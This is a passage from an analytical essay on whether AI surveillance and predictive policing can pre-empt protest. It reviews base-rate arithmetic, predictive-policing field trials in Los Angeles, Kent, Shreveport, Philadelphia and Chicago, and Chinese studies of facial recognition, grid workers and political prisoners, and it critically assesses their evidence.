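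Organisers are rare. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, imagine software that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and is 99 percent accurate. If that figure applies in both directions, the calculation goes like this:

- Of the 10 organisers, the software flags 99 percent, which is about 10 people.
- Of the other 999,990 people, it wrongly flags 1 percent, which is about 10,000 people.
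- About 10 of some 10,010 flags are right, or one in a thousand.

The software performs as well as it did on the photographs. For half its flags to be right, it would have to wrongly flag only one innocent person in 100,000, a thousandth of its current rate. Accuracy is also a poor measure here, because a program that never flagged anybody would be 99.999 percent accurate.

Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. That is true, but two of the inputs can change. Better software can lower the error rate, and the base rate rises in a crisis. If 10,000 of the million people are ready to help organise a march, the same software finds 9,900 of them and wrongly flags 9,900 others, so half the flags are right. By then, however, police have 9,900 real organisers to deal with and can no longer rely on stopping a few people early.

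Police can also search in stages. Suppose they run a second check, also 99 percent accurate, on the 10,010 people the software flagged. About 10 organisers and 100 innocent people remain. A third check leaves about 10 organisers and one innocent person, so about nine in ten of the people still flagged are organisers, compared with one in a thousand after the software's first check.

Running several checks in turn works only if each makes different mistakes from the last. An organiser's sister may share a flat, a phone contract and many friends with the organiser, so checks of calls and locations will both wrongly flag her. Checks that draw on text also fall well short of 99 percent accuracy. *Planned Event Forecasting using Future Mentions and Related Entity Extraction* (2025) describes a system that finds planned unrest in news articles and identifies the entities connected with it. The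 connections it reported were right 64 percent of the time, and it found 63 percent of those it should have.

### The calibration dilemma

Any system that scores people needs a cutoff above which it flags them. If the police lower the cutoff, they catch more organisers but also trouble more innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argue that better AI will not remove it. Apart from the rarity of dissidents, they point out that people who learn what the software looks for will stop doing it, for example by leaving their phones at home. They also expect officials to corrupt the data, because those whose careers depend on local calm have a reason to hide trouble, and those whose superiors want vigilance have a reason to invent it.

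One prediction is "threshold whiplash", in which rulers tighten controls until people are angry and then loosen them quickly. The main example is China's pandemic restrictions, which the government abandoned within weeks of the protests of November 2022. This is a weak test of the dilemma because those restrictions fell on whole cities. The protesters objected to lockdown itself, so perfectly accurate health codes would not have removed their objection.

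The dilemma is sharp when false positives hurt the government, so the government's response matters as much as the software. In the example above, police must deal with about 1,000 flagged people for every organiser. If they detain them all, they need space to hold 1,000 people, and 999 families have a grievance. If an officer instead spends an hour visiting each person to say that the authorities are watching, reaching one organiser takes about 1,000 hours, or a little over half a working year. A government that feared a serious protest might consider that time well spent.

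Mistaken warning visits may even help the state. In Granovetter's square of 100 people, raising everyone's participation threshold by one was enough to prevent the protest, and 10,000 people who have had a warning visit may well be a little more afraid. They may also be furious and tell their neighbours. Anastasopoulos and Lian think that visible mistakes eventually destroy the belief that the state sees everything, which they call "the panopticon bluff", and that fear then turns into anger. This could happen, but their evidence is a handful of national episodes in which software was only one of many causes of anger, and they do not compare places with many police mistakes to places with few.

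A state that regards a whole minority as suspect will not consider detaining an innocent member much of a mistake. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* lists the risk scoring of Uyghurs in Xinjiang among the kinds of control that work as intended.

Narrowing in stages also weakens the dilemma, because a false flag that a later check clears takes up only the effort of checking it. Chinese internet control already works roughly like this. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law 2026) cites leaked material on exported Chinese systems in which software flags suspicious users or traffic, and human analysts then review the alerts, adjust the system's sensitivity and decide what to do. Anastasopoulos and Lian see human review as a bottleneck, and it can be. At an hour each, checking 10,000 flags would keep five or six officers busy for a year. A city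 of a million could manage that once, but checking 10,000 new names every week would take about 250 full-time staff. A government could have language models do part of the checking, but it would then need to know whether their mistakes differ from those of the first program.

Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI helps authoritarian governments identify known people, filter predictable content and sort leads for human reviewers. These uses cover much of what a police force would want. The dilemma therefore applies mostly to governments that search the general population for unknown people and respond harshly to whatever they find.

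### Training data after censorship

Repression can also degrade the data used to train software. Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, calls this the "authoritarian data problem". People who fear punishment stop saying forbidden things, or say them in coded language, so the training data contain few examples of what a censorship model is supposed to catch. Yang tested the idea in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* with an experiment on Chinese censorship.

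*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell 2023) describes a test in which Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and scored them for political sensitivity with a model that a Chinese social media company used. The model's accuracy fell as repression rose, and it fell further during political crises. Margaret Roberts, a political scientist who has written with Yang, explained the drop during crises in an interview with Truex, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* She said that people suddenly say the things they have been holding back, and the model has not been trained on anything like them.

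Yang then tried to repair the model. Training it on more Chinese posts made a negligible difference because their writers were also censoring themselves. Training it on Chinese-language posts from Twitter, whose users could write more freely, improved it significantly. A censor can therefore use freer speech from abroad to learn what its own citizens are afraid to write, though Law is more skeptical of this remedy because political talk on Western platforms is not much like the coded talk on Weibo. Law also reports that, in simulations, foreign data did not fully make up for the loss.

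Yang's abstract and Farrell's account give the direction of these effects but no percentages. A censor might not notice a two-point drop in accuracy, but a thirty-point drop would let through a lot of material it meant to block.

There is independent evidence that censorship changes what software learns. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, trained one version of language software on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese online encyclopedia, and another on the uncensored Chinese edition of Wikipedia. The two versions associated quite different adjectives with democracy, freedom and collective action. The experiment did not test how well the software would spot a dissident.

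The problem probably depends on the kind of data. People can keep quiet about politics, but they cannot easily hide their faces or stop travelling to work, so a state that watches its citizens closely collects more images and records of their movements. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) argues that authoritarian states can use surveillance data to improve their surveillance software, which then gathers more data. Both arguments can be right, in which case repression would make software better at finding a person the police already know about and worse at working out what everybody else thinks.

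Newer language models may have weakened the limit that Yang found, though the experiment did not test them. Models trained on a large part of the internet have been exposed to plenty of uncensored argument, and the Bolivian system shows that software can now sort text by a written description with no local examples. Censors can also catch up quickly. When a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and immortality in September 2025, talk about their conversation rose on Chinese platforms before the authorities suppressed it. Law describes a WeChat user who sent a colleague a private joke about the conversation. The message disappeared from the sender's phone and never reached the colleague.

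## Field trials and audits of predictive policing

The American analysts who received the EMBERS warnings did nothing to stop the protests. Police forces do act on crime forecasts, and researchers have compared the results with those of officers working without them. The evidence on predictive policing is better than on any other use of pre-emptive enforcement.

Predictive policing tools are mainly of two kinds. Place-based tools forecast where and when crimes will occur, usually by marking small boxes on a map for officers to patrol. Person-based tools score individuals on their risk of committing a serious crime or becoming a victim of one. *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026), a review by the American think tank R Street Institute, traces the term's popularity to the late 2000s, when William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles police, began working with federal officials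 on forecasting. The main trials ran between 2011 and 2016 and used much simpler software than police can buy today. They are better evidence of what happens when officers act on forecasts than of how accurate forecasts can become.

### Los Angeles and Kent

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, borrowed a model from seismology, where one earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks nearby. They divided police areas into boxes 150 metres square and estimated the rate of crime in each:

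rate = μ + Σ θω e^(−ωd)

Here μ is the box's long-run rate, estimated from the past year. The sum runs over earlier crimes in the box, and d is the time since each one. θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and ω is how fast that effect fades. If θ were 0.2, five burglaries would lead on average to one more. The program ranked the boxes every day and marked the top 20 for each shift.

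A police analyst also marked 20 boxes on the map, after hours of studying crime reports. To compare the analyst's forecasts with the algorithm's, the researchers counted the crimes in boxes that officers had not been sent to patrol. In Kent, in south-east England, the trial consisted only of this comparison, and no officers acted on the forecasts.

| Police area | Share of land inside the boxes | Crimes the analyst caught | Crimes the software caught |
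|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 0.11% | 6.8% | 9.8% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 0.12% | 4.0% | 6.8% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 1.32% | 2.1% | 4.7% |

The software seems to have outperformed the analyst partly because it kept selecting the same places. In Southwest, 97 percent of its boxes reappeared the next day, compared with 27 percent of the boxes chosen by the analyst, who tended to select the sites of the latest crimes.

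These percentages measure recall, the share of crimes that fell inside the boxes. Precision, the share of boxes that contained a crime, was much lower. In Southwest, about 4,700 of the software's boxes contained 46 crimes, so roughly 99 boxes in 100 were empty. The Markup, an American newsroom, found something similar in 2023 when it checked 23,631 forecasts that the same company's software had made for Plainfield, New Jersey. Fewer than 100 of them, under half a percent, matched a crime of the predicted type that someone later reported. The Plainfield test was stricter because a forecast also had to get the type of crime right, so the two results are closer than their reputations suggest. Any short-term forecast for one city block will usually be wrong, because most blocks have no crime on most days.

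Los Angeles also tested whether patrolling the boxes reduced crime. On each of 510 days in three police divisions, a random draw decided whether officers received the software's boxes or the analyst's. The maps looked identical, and officers did not know there were two kinds. They visited the boxes whenever they had time between calls.

On software days, every extra 1,000 minutes of patrol in the boxes was associated with about one fewer crime in the division. At the average level of patrol, that is 4.3 fewer crimes a week, a 7.4 percent reduction. On analyst days, the estimated effect was less than half as large and not statistically significant. CEBCP's *Micro Places*, an entry in a database that rates policing studies, rates the trial as very rigorous and the method as effective.

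The randomisation does not support the 7.4 percent figure as well as that rating implies. The draw determined whether officers received the software's boxes or the analyst's, but not how long they spent in them. Officers have less time for the boxes on busy days, which may also have more burglaries, so the same pattern could appear even if the patrols did nothing. The gap between the software's effect and the analyst's could also easily be due to chance. Comparing crime on software days and analyst days avoids the first problem and shows very little difference. Foothill division recorded 346 crimes on 62 software days and 347 on 62 analyst days. Southwest recorded 981 and 986, on 117 days each. North Hollywood had 8.7 a day with the software and 8.9 with the analyst. The software may have helped slightly, but the trial was too small to detect an effect of that size. Two of its authors had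 co-founded PredPol, which sold the software.

### Shreveport and Philadelphia

In 2012, police in Shreveport, Louisiana, tried their own forecasting model. It estimated the chance that each block would have at least one property crime in the coming month, and maps showed blocks above 40 percent in orange and those above 60 percent in red. Three districts used the maps to direct overtime patrols, while three similar districts sent overtime patrols where crimes had recently clustered. RAND, an American research institute, evaluated the trial and found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with forecasts.

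With six districts, the trial could have detected only a large effect. Monthly hours spent on the effort also fell by more than 60 percent over the trial. In the first four months, two of the forecast districts had 35 percent less property crime than their comparison districts, but the reduction did not last. Those two districts had put in far more hours than the third and used a different strategy, so it is impossible to tell whether the maps, the method or the extra policing caused the early drop.

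Officers in the coloured blocks looked for people who were breaking minor ordinances or seemed suspicious, stopped them and checked their records. They searched those with a serious record and asked the others for information about local crime. This matters for the question of tolerated rule-breaking because a forecast of burglary led police to enforce minor ordinances more strictly on particular blocks, against people whom nobody suspected of burglary.

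*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger experiment, run in 2015 and 2016, that randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups. Each day, commercial software chose three areas in each district, each about the size of a city block, for an eight-hour shift. In one group, officers heard about the areas at roll-call. A second group also assigned a marked police car to them, and a third assigned an unmarked car. The fourth group carried on as usual without the software. The software varied its choices slightly because officers in another city had complained that returning to the same place was boring.

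Property crime in and around the chosen areas was 31 percent lower with marked cars, and no other approach tested produced a meaningful reduction. Ratcliffe's online summary, *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment*, reports that this was about three fewer crimes per district over three months and was not statistically significant. A car on patrol for eight hours a day would have taken about 240 hours to prevent each crime. In a separate three-month phase, the patrols did not reduce violent crime. CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment*, a review on the US Justice Department's site for rating crime programmes, concludes that overall the experiment did not have its intended effects.

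Telling officers where to look had no measurable effect, and neither did plain-clothes surveillance. If the marked-car result is real, the patrols worked because people could see them. The trial could not show whether the forecasts mattered, because it did not test marked cars in areas chosen another way.

### Chicago's list of people

On 26 March 2013 the Chicago police gave their district commanders the Strategic Subjects List, which named 426 people they considered at high risk of involvement in gun violence. The scoring model counted the people someone had been arrested with who later became homicide victims, and the victims who had been arrested with one of that person's co-arrestees, giving more weight to recent links. A person could therefore score highly without any record of violence. Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*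 (2016) recounts the case of Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no violent criminal record who learned that he was on the list when an officer came to his home to warn him against committing further crimes.

*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared people on Chicago's Strategic Subjects List, a police list of people judged to be at high risk of involvement in gun violence, with others who had similar scores and arrest histories but were not on it. Over the following year, people on the list were no more or less likely to be shot or killed, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Monthly homicides in the city fell by about four after the list came out, but the decline had begun earlier, and the researchers found a similar drop when they tested other start months.

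The researchers also found that commanders had received little guidance on what to do with the names on the list. In 43 interviews across all 22 districts, most described sending officers to visit people on the list, or telling officers to talk to them if they happened to see them. At more than two thirds of the 48 management presentations the researchers observed, nobody mentioned the list. When senior officers did give advice, it included finding ways to detain people on the list for longer, instead of arresting them for minor offences that would lead to immediate release.

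Saunders and colleagues suspect that some officers used the list to find suspects for shootings that had already happened. If so, a list meant for prevention, including the protection of likely victims, had become a list of suspects, and the extra arrests may not mean that the people on it were more violent than the comparison group. The comparison group was not chosen at random, so some hidden difference between the groups could also explain the arrests.

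### How a forecast can confirm itself

Police records contain the crimes that police know about, which depend partly on where officers go. If software learns from those records and then directs officers, its forecasts affect later records.

Suppose two neighbourhoods, north and south, have the same amount of drug use, and police normally record 10 drug offences a month in each. One month, by chance, they record 11 in the north.

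1. The software ranks the north higher and sends the only spare patrol there.
2. The patrol finds five offences that nobody would otherwise have recorded. The same number go unseen in the south.
3. The month's records now show 15 offences in the north and 10 in the south, so the forecast appears to have been right.
4. The software learns from the new records and sends the patrol north again.

After 12 months of this, the records show 191 offences in the north and 130 in the south, although drug use is still the same in both.

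In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) ran a published version of PredPol's algorithm on 2010 drug-crime records from Oakland, California. Police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in West Oakland and around International Boulevard as elsewhere, while survey-based estimates suggested that drug users lived all over the city. In the simulation, the algorithm sent police back to the places with the most arrests, which were largely Black and Latino neighbourhoods. When Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols would find additional crime there, the algorithm concentrated on those places even more. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* adds that this would happen even if the original data were perfectly representative.

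Lum and Isaac simulated a use that PredPol did not recommend. The company's founders tested their software on burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which police mostly learn about from victims. In the example above, if the records held only victims' reports, the patrol would add nothing to the north's total. It might scare off some thieves, and then the north's count would fall and the software would send the patrol elsewhere. The Los Angeles data offer weak support for this. In Southwest, 4.7 percent of crimes fell inside the software's boxes when officers stayed away and 3.9 percent when they patrolled, whereas a feedback loop should have pushed the figure up. The counts were 46 and 38, so the difference could easily be chance.

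Victims' reports can be biased too. Where people distrust the police, they may report fewer thefts, and the software will then underestimate crime there. That error does not grow by itself unless patrols change how willing people are to report.

Studies of actual use have reached different conclusions because they make different comparisons. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, re-examined the Los Angeles trial and found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days when patrols followed the software's forecasts and days when they followed analysts' forecasts. The software therefore appeared no worse than the analysts on this measure, but the analysts may have been biased themselves. The Markup (2021) examined millions of PredPol forecasts and found that they fell disproportionately on neighbourhoods with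 more Black, Latino and low-income residents. The company says its algorithm does not use data on race, but location can be closely correlated with race.

### Withdrawals and new projects

Most of the tools in these trials are no longer in use. Kent stopped using PredPol in 2018, Chicago retired its list in 2019 and Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020. The company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. *Research in Brief*, an article on the Philadelphia trial in *Police Chief*, a magazine for senior officers, describes predictive policing as having been "all the rage" a few years earlier.

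Predictive policing continued after those products ended. Amnesty International's British branch reported in February 2025 that 32 police forces in the United Kingdom had used place-based tools and 11 had used person-based ones. It called for a ban, arguing that the tools repeat the racial bias in police records. The European Union already prohibits some crime predictions about individuals. In August 2025 the British government announced a national crime map, due to be working by 2030, that would use AI to forecast where crimes such as knife attacks were likely.

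In April 2025 Statewatch, a civil liberties group, published documents about a Ministry of Justice study originally called the Homicide Prediction Project. The ministry was using police and probation records on at least 100,000 people to see whether more data would better identify people likely to kill. It said the work was for research only and used data only on people with at least one conviction. Statewatch said the documents indicated that the study also used data on victims and others without convictions. Chicago's experience suggests asking early how officials would use the scores. Killers are so rare that most people with a high score will never kill anyone, and Chicago's commanders did not know what to do with 426 names.

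In September 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that US Border Patrol units were analysing Americans' financial activity and other data, then passing leads to local police, who pulled over drivers not suspected of any specific crime. According to the report, which Techdirt quoted in its *predictive policing* coverage, police look at a driver because of a forecast and can use a minor traffic breach as the legal ground for stopping the car.

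### What carries over to protest

The software in Los Angeles and Kent benefited from crime's tendency to recur in the same places. Protest does too, but a government already knows its main squares and needs to know when people will gather. Unlike burglars, organisers often announce the date. However, the Los Angeles trial lasted months, and neither officers nor offenders knew which boxes the software had chosen. Protesters who face the same system for years can learn which places it targets and change their plans.

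The defence that predictive policing can rely on victims' reports does not work for dissent, because a private opinion has no victim to report it, though some people do inform on others. Records of dissent come mainly from surveillance, as drug records come mainly from patrols. Police who watch one university closely will record more dissidents there than at a university they ignore, and software trained on those records will direct them to keep watching it. Police can credit the surveillance if the campus stays quiet and call for more if students protest.

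If police arrested 50 people at one march, a count of co-arrests like Chicago's would link each of them to 49 others, many of them strangers. Those links may be poor evidence that any of them will organise the next march, but they would give police a list of people to visit.

Protesters can take little reassurance from Chicago's null result. The list failed to prevent shootings at least partly because commanders had no clear idea of how to use it. A political police force that wants the people on a list questioned, as in Xinjiang, does not have that problem. Even its mistaken visits may deter others who hear of them. The Philadelphia results are weak but consistent with this, since only the police cars that people could recognise seemed to make a difference.

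The Shreveport and Philadelphia trials suggest a more practical limit on governments, which need officers to act on the forecasts. Shreveport's patrols dwindled as resources ran low and staff took leave, and in Philadelphia, simply telling officers about the forecasts had no measurable effect. In Los Angeles, officers had to log when they entered and left each box, so researchers could see who had spent time there. A government that checked compliance this way might get more work from its officers, but it would still have to pay them, perhaps for something like the 240 hours of patrol it took to prevent each crime in Philadelphia.

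A government would find it very hard to learn whether pre-emptive enforcement against protest had worked. Researchers in Philadelphia compared 20 districts and still could not show that a 31 percent fall in property crime was statistically significant. A country with two large marches a year would need several decades of records to detect a one-third fall in their number.

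## Statistical studies of AI surveillance and protest

China has enough protests for statistical study. According to *Selection and Description Bias in Protest Reporting by Government and News Media* (Zhang, Lu and Bai, 2023), the Ministry of Public Security counted 87,000 "mass incidents" in 2005 and then stopped publishing a total. Most Chinese protests are local disputes about money. Zhang and Pan, who built software to find protests in Weibo posts, report that unpaid wages, property and land accounted for 72 percent of the protests whose cause they could identify. Chinese authorities also publish many of their contracts for surveillance equipment, so researchers can see which cities bought what and when.

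### Facial recognition and the weather

Police tend to buy surveillance equipment after unrest, so simply comparing cities can make the equipment look useless, because the cities with the most equipment are often the ones with the most protest. Comparing a city before and after a purchase can make the equipment look more effective than it is. In the Chinese data, a city with ten more episodes of unrest than usual in one quarter has, on average, only about three more than usual in the next. If police buy cameras after such a spike, the cameras will seem to have caused the decline.

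Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, used the weather to get around this problem. They took 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports around the world. They combined these with 2,997,105 government contracts, of which 28,023 were between public security bodies, mainly the police, and firms that make facial recognition. One contract, signed in Heilongjiang province in 2018, was for a system covering at least 30 million people. They compared prefectures, each of which is usually a city and the counties around it.

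They first confirmed that unrest leads police to buy more facial recognition technology. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (about 18 more episodes), police contracts for facial recognition rose by 0.20 standard deviations (roughly 0.7 of a contract) in the following quarter. Purchases had barely risen beforehand, so police seem to have been reacting to unrest more than preparing for it.

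Something else, such as a local property boom, could still have caused both the protests and the purchases. The weather can affect whether people go out to protest, but it is unlikely to be the reason for a property boom. Beraja and colleagues used it as follows:

1. They collected 18 daily weather measures for each prefecture, including rain, thunder, wind speed and visibility, and allowed them to combine.
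2. A statistical program selected the combinations that best predicted unrest. It could give them more weight on days when unrest had broken out elsewhere in China, because the weather makes no difference when nobody wants to protest.
3. They added up the predicted unrest for each prefecture and quarter, and used it in place of the actual unrest.

Unrest predicted in this way raised purchases by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, nearly twice the original estimate. But the method splits the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 splits was only 0.24.

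Beraja and colleagues then used the same predictions to find out whether the technology works. They asked whether protest weather, meaning conditions that usually go with unrest, led to less unrest in prefectures where police already had more facial recognition. If such weather normally brings four extra episodes of unrest, it would bring about three in a prefecture whose police had one standard deviation more facial recognition than average. They repeated the test for other equipment:

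| Equipment that local authorities had already bought | Effect of protest weather on unrest, for each extra standard deviation of equipment |
|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | A quarter smaller |
| Police facial recognition together with high-resolution cameras | More than half smaller |
| Police cameras alone | No reliable change |
| Facial recognition for schools, hospitals and other non-police bodies | About 5 percent smaller, which could be chance |

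The comparison with schools and hospitals matters because a city that buys a lot of technology may be richer or better run. If that explained the result, facial recognition in schools and hospitals should also have been associated with less unrest. Beraja and colleagues also checked whether past unrest, police hiring or local leaders' career prospects explained the effect, and found that they did not.

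The 95 percent confidence interval for police facial recognition runs from almost no effect to a reduction of about half. If the police and non-police estimates are independent, they differ by about one and a half standard errors, so the difference could be chance. The purchases, unlike the weather, were not random, and cities that bought more for the police may have differed in unmeasured ways, such as how strictly they censored the news. Weather alone did not predict unrest well, so "protest weather" partly reflects how much unrest there was in the rest of China.

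The result also concerns only how much unrest increases when conditions favour it. In a quarter with average weather, one standard deviation more police facial recognition was associated with about 0.15 fewer episodes of unrest, where the average was 2.4. That difference almost disappeared once Beraja and colleagues controlled for population. Facial recognition may do little to reduce unrest in ordinary times, or its effect may be partly hidden because cities with more unrest buy more of it. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

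### Cameras without software

A camera without facial recognition can record protesters but cannot easily identify them. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, examines whether being watched is enough to deter people from protesting. It counts cameras on the street instead of relying on contracts. The researchers used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images from 577,637 locations in China, then linked the results to 136,330 protests and to each city's purchases of facial recognition.

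Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, and the association was strongest where cameras were densest. Cameras alone had no reliable effect on the total number of protests in a city, but they reduced protests within about 200 metres. There were signs of a slight increase between 200 and 400 metres away, possibly because protesters had moved there, and no effect beyond 400 metres.

A small shift of this kind is hard to detect. The ring between 200 and 400 metres from a camera has three times the area of the circle inside it. If cameras pushed 30 protests from the circle into the ring, protests per hectare would rise in the ring by only a third as much as they fell in the circle. Researchers would therefore expect to find weak evidence of displacement even if most of the protests had moved.

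A crowd protects its members only while police can punish a limited number of them. Cameras alone do not raise that limit much, because an officer still has to identify the people in the picture. Software that identifies people lets police visit them the following week, or before the next march.

The 200-metre result needs precise locations, which protest data rarely include. The total of 136,330 matches Zhang and Pan's Weibo dataset, which is presumably the source. Only 3.3 percent of its protest posts had exact coordinates. Zhang and Pan located the others, where they could, from county and prefecture names in the text. Unless the researchers found a better way to locate those posts, the 200-metre result depends on the small minority of protesters who shared their exact position. People near a camera may be less willing to share theirs, which would make protests near cameras seem rarer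 than they were.

### The neighbourhood staff

Chinese cities employ people to do much of the surveillance that outsiders attribute to cameras. Under a system called grid management, local governments divide neighbourhoods into small areas and assign a worker to each. ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, quotes a former mayor of Guangzhou who expected a grid worker responsible for 200 families to be able to count every family member within six months. The political scientist Minxin Pei argues that the strength of Chinese surveillance lies more in its informers and state workers than in its technology (Cheung 2024, *Minxin Pei*).

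In *Under Watchful Eyes*, Guo (2024) interviewed neighbourhood workers and found that many neighbourhoods score them each month out of ten points. Workers lose one point for neglecting to visit people on the watch list, such as former protesters, and two to five points for failing to settle a complaint before it turns into collective action. Lost points can reduce their pay, and because they are not formal government employees, they can also be dismissed for a poor record.

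In Guo's statistical analysis, places with more of these workers had fewer protests, and so did places with more cameras. But only the workers made it less likely that a complaint would grow into unrest. Guo explains that the workers know what each resident wants and fears, so they can promise some people attention and warn others about the consequences of making trouble, which cameras cannot do.

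Guo finds that cameras reduce protests, but Beraja and colleagues and *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* detect no reliable citywide effect from cameras alone. One possible reason is that cities with many cameras also tend to have facial recognition, and a study that does not separate the two will attribute their combined effect to the cameras. All three agree that adding cameras is not enough to stop a grievance from turning into a protest.

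Grid workers can also neglect their rounds or falsely report that an area is calm. Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown University who also worked on the Weibo dataset, argues that the Chinese government has responded by putting its own staff under digital surveillance. *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance*, by Brown's Population Studies and Training Center, describes the research, which uses the term "two-layer panopticon" for the result. Grid workers must carry smartphones that track their movements, and must upload live photographs to prove that they are on patrol. Some cities also use body cameras and software that checks whether workers have responded to reports.

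Zhang's team used 51,611 procurement contracts to identify cities that monitored the public and cities that monitored their own workers. Protests fell by a statistically significant amount in cities that adopted digital monitoring of grid workers. Surveillance of the public also reduced protest, and each kind of monitoring reduced protest without the other. Zhang adds that monitoring staff is cheaper than monitoring everyone and meets less public opposition.

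This finding is compatible with Guo's. If neighbourhood workers keep complaints from spreading, a city can expect to benefit from making them do their rounds. The finding also complicates the results for facial recognition. The contracts counted in that study include those of "smart city" offices and of the departments responsible for political stability, which are plausible buyers of systems for tracking grid workers. Some of the effect that Beraja and colleagues attribute to facial recognition may come from supervising staff.

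GPS can show that a worker walked the route, but not that the worker reported honestly. Workers who lose up to five points over a protest have a strong reason to leave it out of their reports. A ruler who can check on subordinates also depends less on their loyalty, which matters for arguments about lock-in. However, a city's protest count cannot show how staff would behave if the government were about to fall.

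### More arrests and less welfare

Surveillance can also leave people who never protest worse off. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) argues that rulers who cannot tell determined opponents from mildly dissatisfied citizens have to keep most people content, for example with welfare payments. Rulers who can identify their determined opponents can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

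Xu studied the Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance programme that China began funding in 2001. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner (someone known for taking complaints to higher authorities) bought a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras. Counties received the systems at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had a system with changes over the same period in counties that did not.

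After the first phase, public security spending rose 3.6 to 11.6 percent more in counties with completed systems than in the others. The two figures come from different statistical methods, and Xu treats them as lower and upper limits for the true effect. In a separate calculation in yuan, security spending rose by about 29 million more per county, while welfare spending rose by about 31 million less and agricultural spending by about 10 million less. The combined shortfall in welfare and agriculture was larger than the extra security spending, so a shift of money from welfare to the police does not fully explain it.

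For the second phase, Xu used a database of political prisoners compiled by a US congressional commission, mostly from lists kept by human rights groups. Counties in the camera pilot had about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than they otherwise would have. The average was 0.13, so the number almost doubled. This is about one more recorded prisoner per county every ten years, or around 60 a year across the 660 pilot counties. Most prisoners in the database were imprisoned for speech, association or spreading information, which are things protest organisers do. The effect remained when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang.

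Threshold models of protest show that a few arrests can have a large effect if police choose the right people. Xu does not measure protest, however, so these results cannot show whether the arrests prevented any. The database also misses detentions that human rights groups never learned about, and those groups may hear more about counties where police have better equipment and arrest people over what they write online. The results held when Xu excluded the internet-related cases.

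By 2017, counties with and without the pilot again had similar numbers of political prisoners. Xu suggests that police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or that dissidents may have learned to hide, but could not test either explanation. Other counties had also been installing cameras by then, which would narrow the gap even if nobody changed their behaviour.

The evidence about welfare is less convincing than the evidence about arrests. After the second phase, grain output fell by about 5 percent and hospital beds by 2 percent relative to counties outside the pilot, but there was no detectable change in the number of welfare centres or school pupils. Xu treats farm output as a sign of government support for farmers, but it may have fallen because counties that install street cameras are also turning farmland into towns. The figures on first-phase welfare spending avoid this problem,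 but Xu identified the early finishers from a list of about 40 prefectures whose police had won a ministry award for their work on the project. A government keen enough on policing to win an award may have been about to change its budget anyway, though this is less likely because spending had followed similar trends in the two groups until then.

### Counting protests in a censored country

Apart from Xu's, these studies all depend on counts of protests that the Chinese authorities would prefer people not to see. The counts differ enormously. Zhang and Pan compared several sources for the first half of 2016:

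| Source | How it finds protests | Protests found |
|---|---|---|
| Wickedonna | Two activists collecting posts by hand | 11,085 |
| Zhang and Pan's dataset | Software reading Weibo | 10,499 |
| China Labour Bulletin | Labour protests from several sources | 1,455 |
| GDELT | Software reading world news | 299 |
| WiseNews | Software reading Chinese-language newspapers | 276 |

GDELT, the source that Beraja and colleagues used, contains about 3 percent as many protests as the Weibo dataset. Ethnic and religious conflicts make up 40 percent of GDELT's protests, but less than half a percent of those on Weibo. GDELT's software, which collects events from the news, can also report protests that never happened. Northeastern University described a test, not specific to China, in which only 21 percent of GDELT's protest events referred to real protests. Protests also make up only about 25 percent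 of the unrest that Beraja and colleagues counted in the average prefecture and quarter. The rest are demands, such as calls for a policy change, and threats, such as a threatened boycott.

Beraja and colleagues argue that the Chinese authorities do not generally censor news of local unrest, and that GDELT's counts resemble those from Radio Free Asia. They also obtained similar results for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently from one another. But Zhang and colleagues found that news organisations' accounts on Weibo mentioned only 6.3 percent of the protests that ordinary users had posted about, and government accounts mentioned 0.4 percent. News accounts tended to avoid protests directed at the government, which matter most for the cost of dissent.

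Even when a dataset misses most protests, random gaps usually make a real effect harder to find rather than create a false one. But the gaps may be larger where surveillance is stronger, which could produce a false result. If a city that buys facial recognition for its police also puts more pressure on journalists, its unrest will seem to fall whether or not fewer people protest.

Social media data partly avoid this problem. Zhang and Pan collected Weibo posts as they appeared in January 2018 and checked which ones the censors later removed. If they had collected the posts after the deletions, they would have missed 67 of 971 protests, or 6.9 percent. Chinese censors mostly remove topics that attract a lot of attention, so posts about small protests often stay online. The test could not count posts that people were too frightened to write. Someone who has just learned that the police can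 identify everyone at a protest may well attend it but not post about it afterwards.

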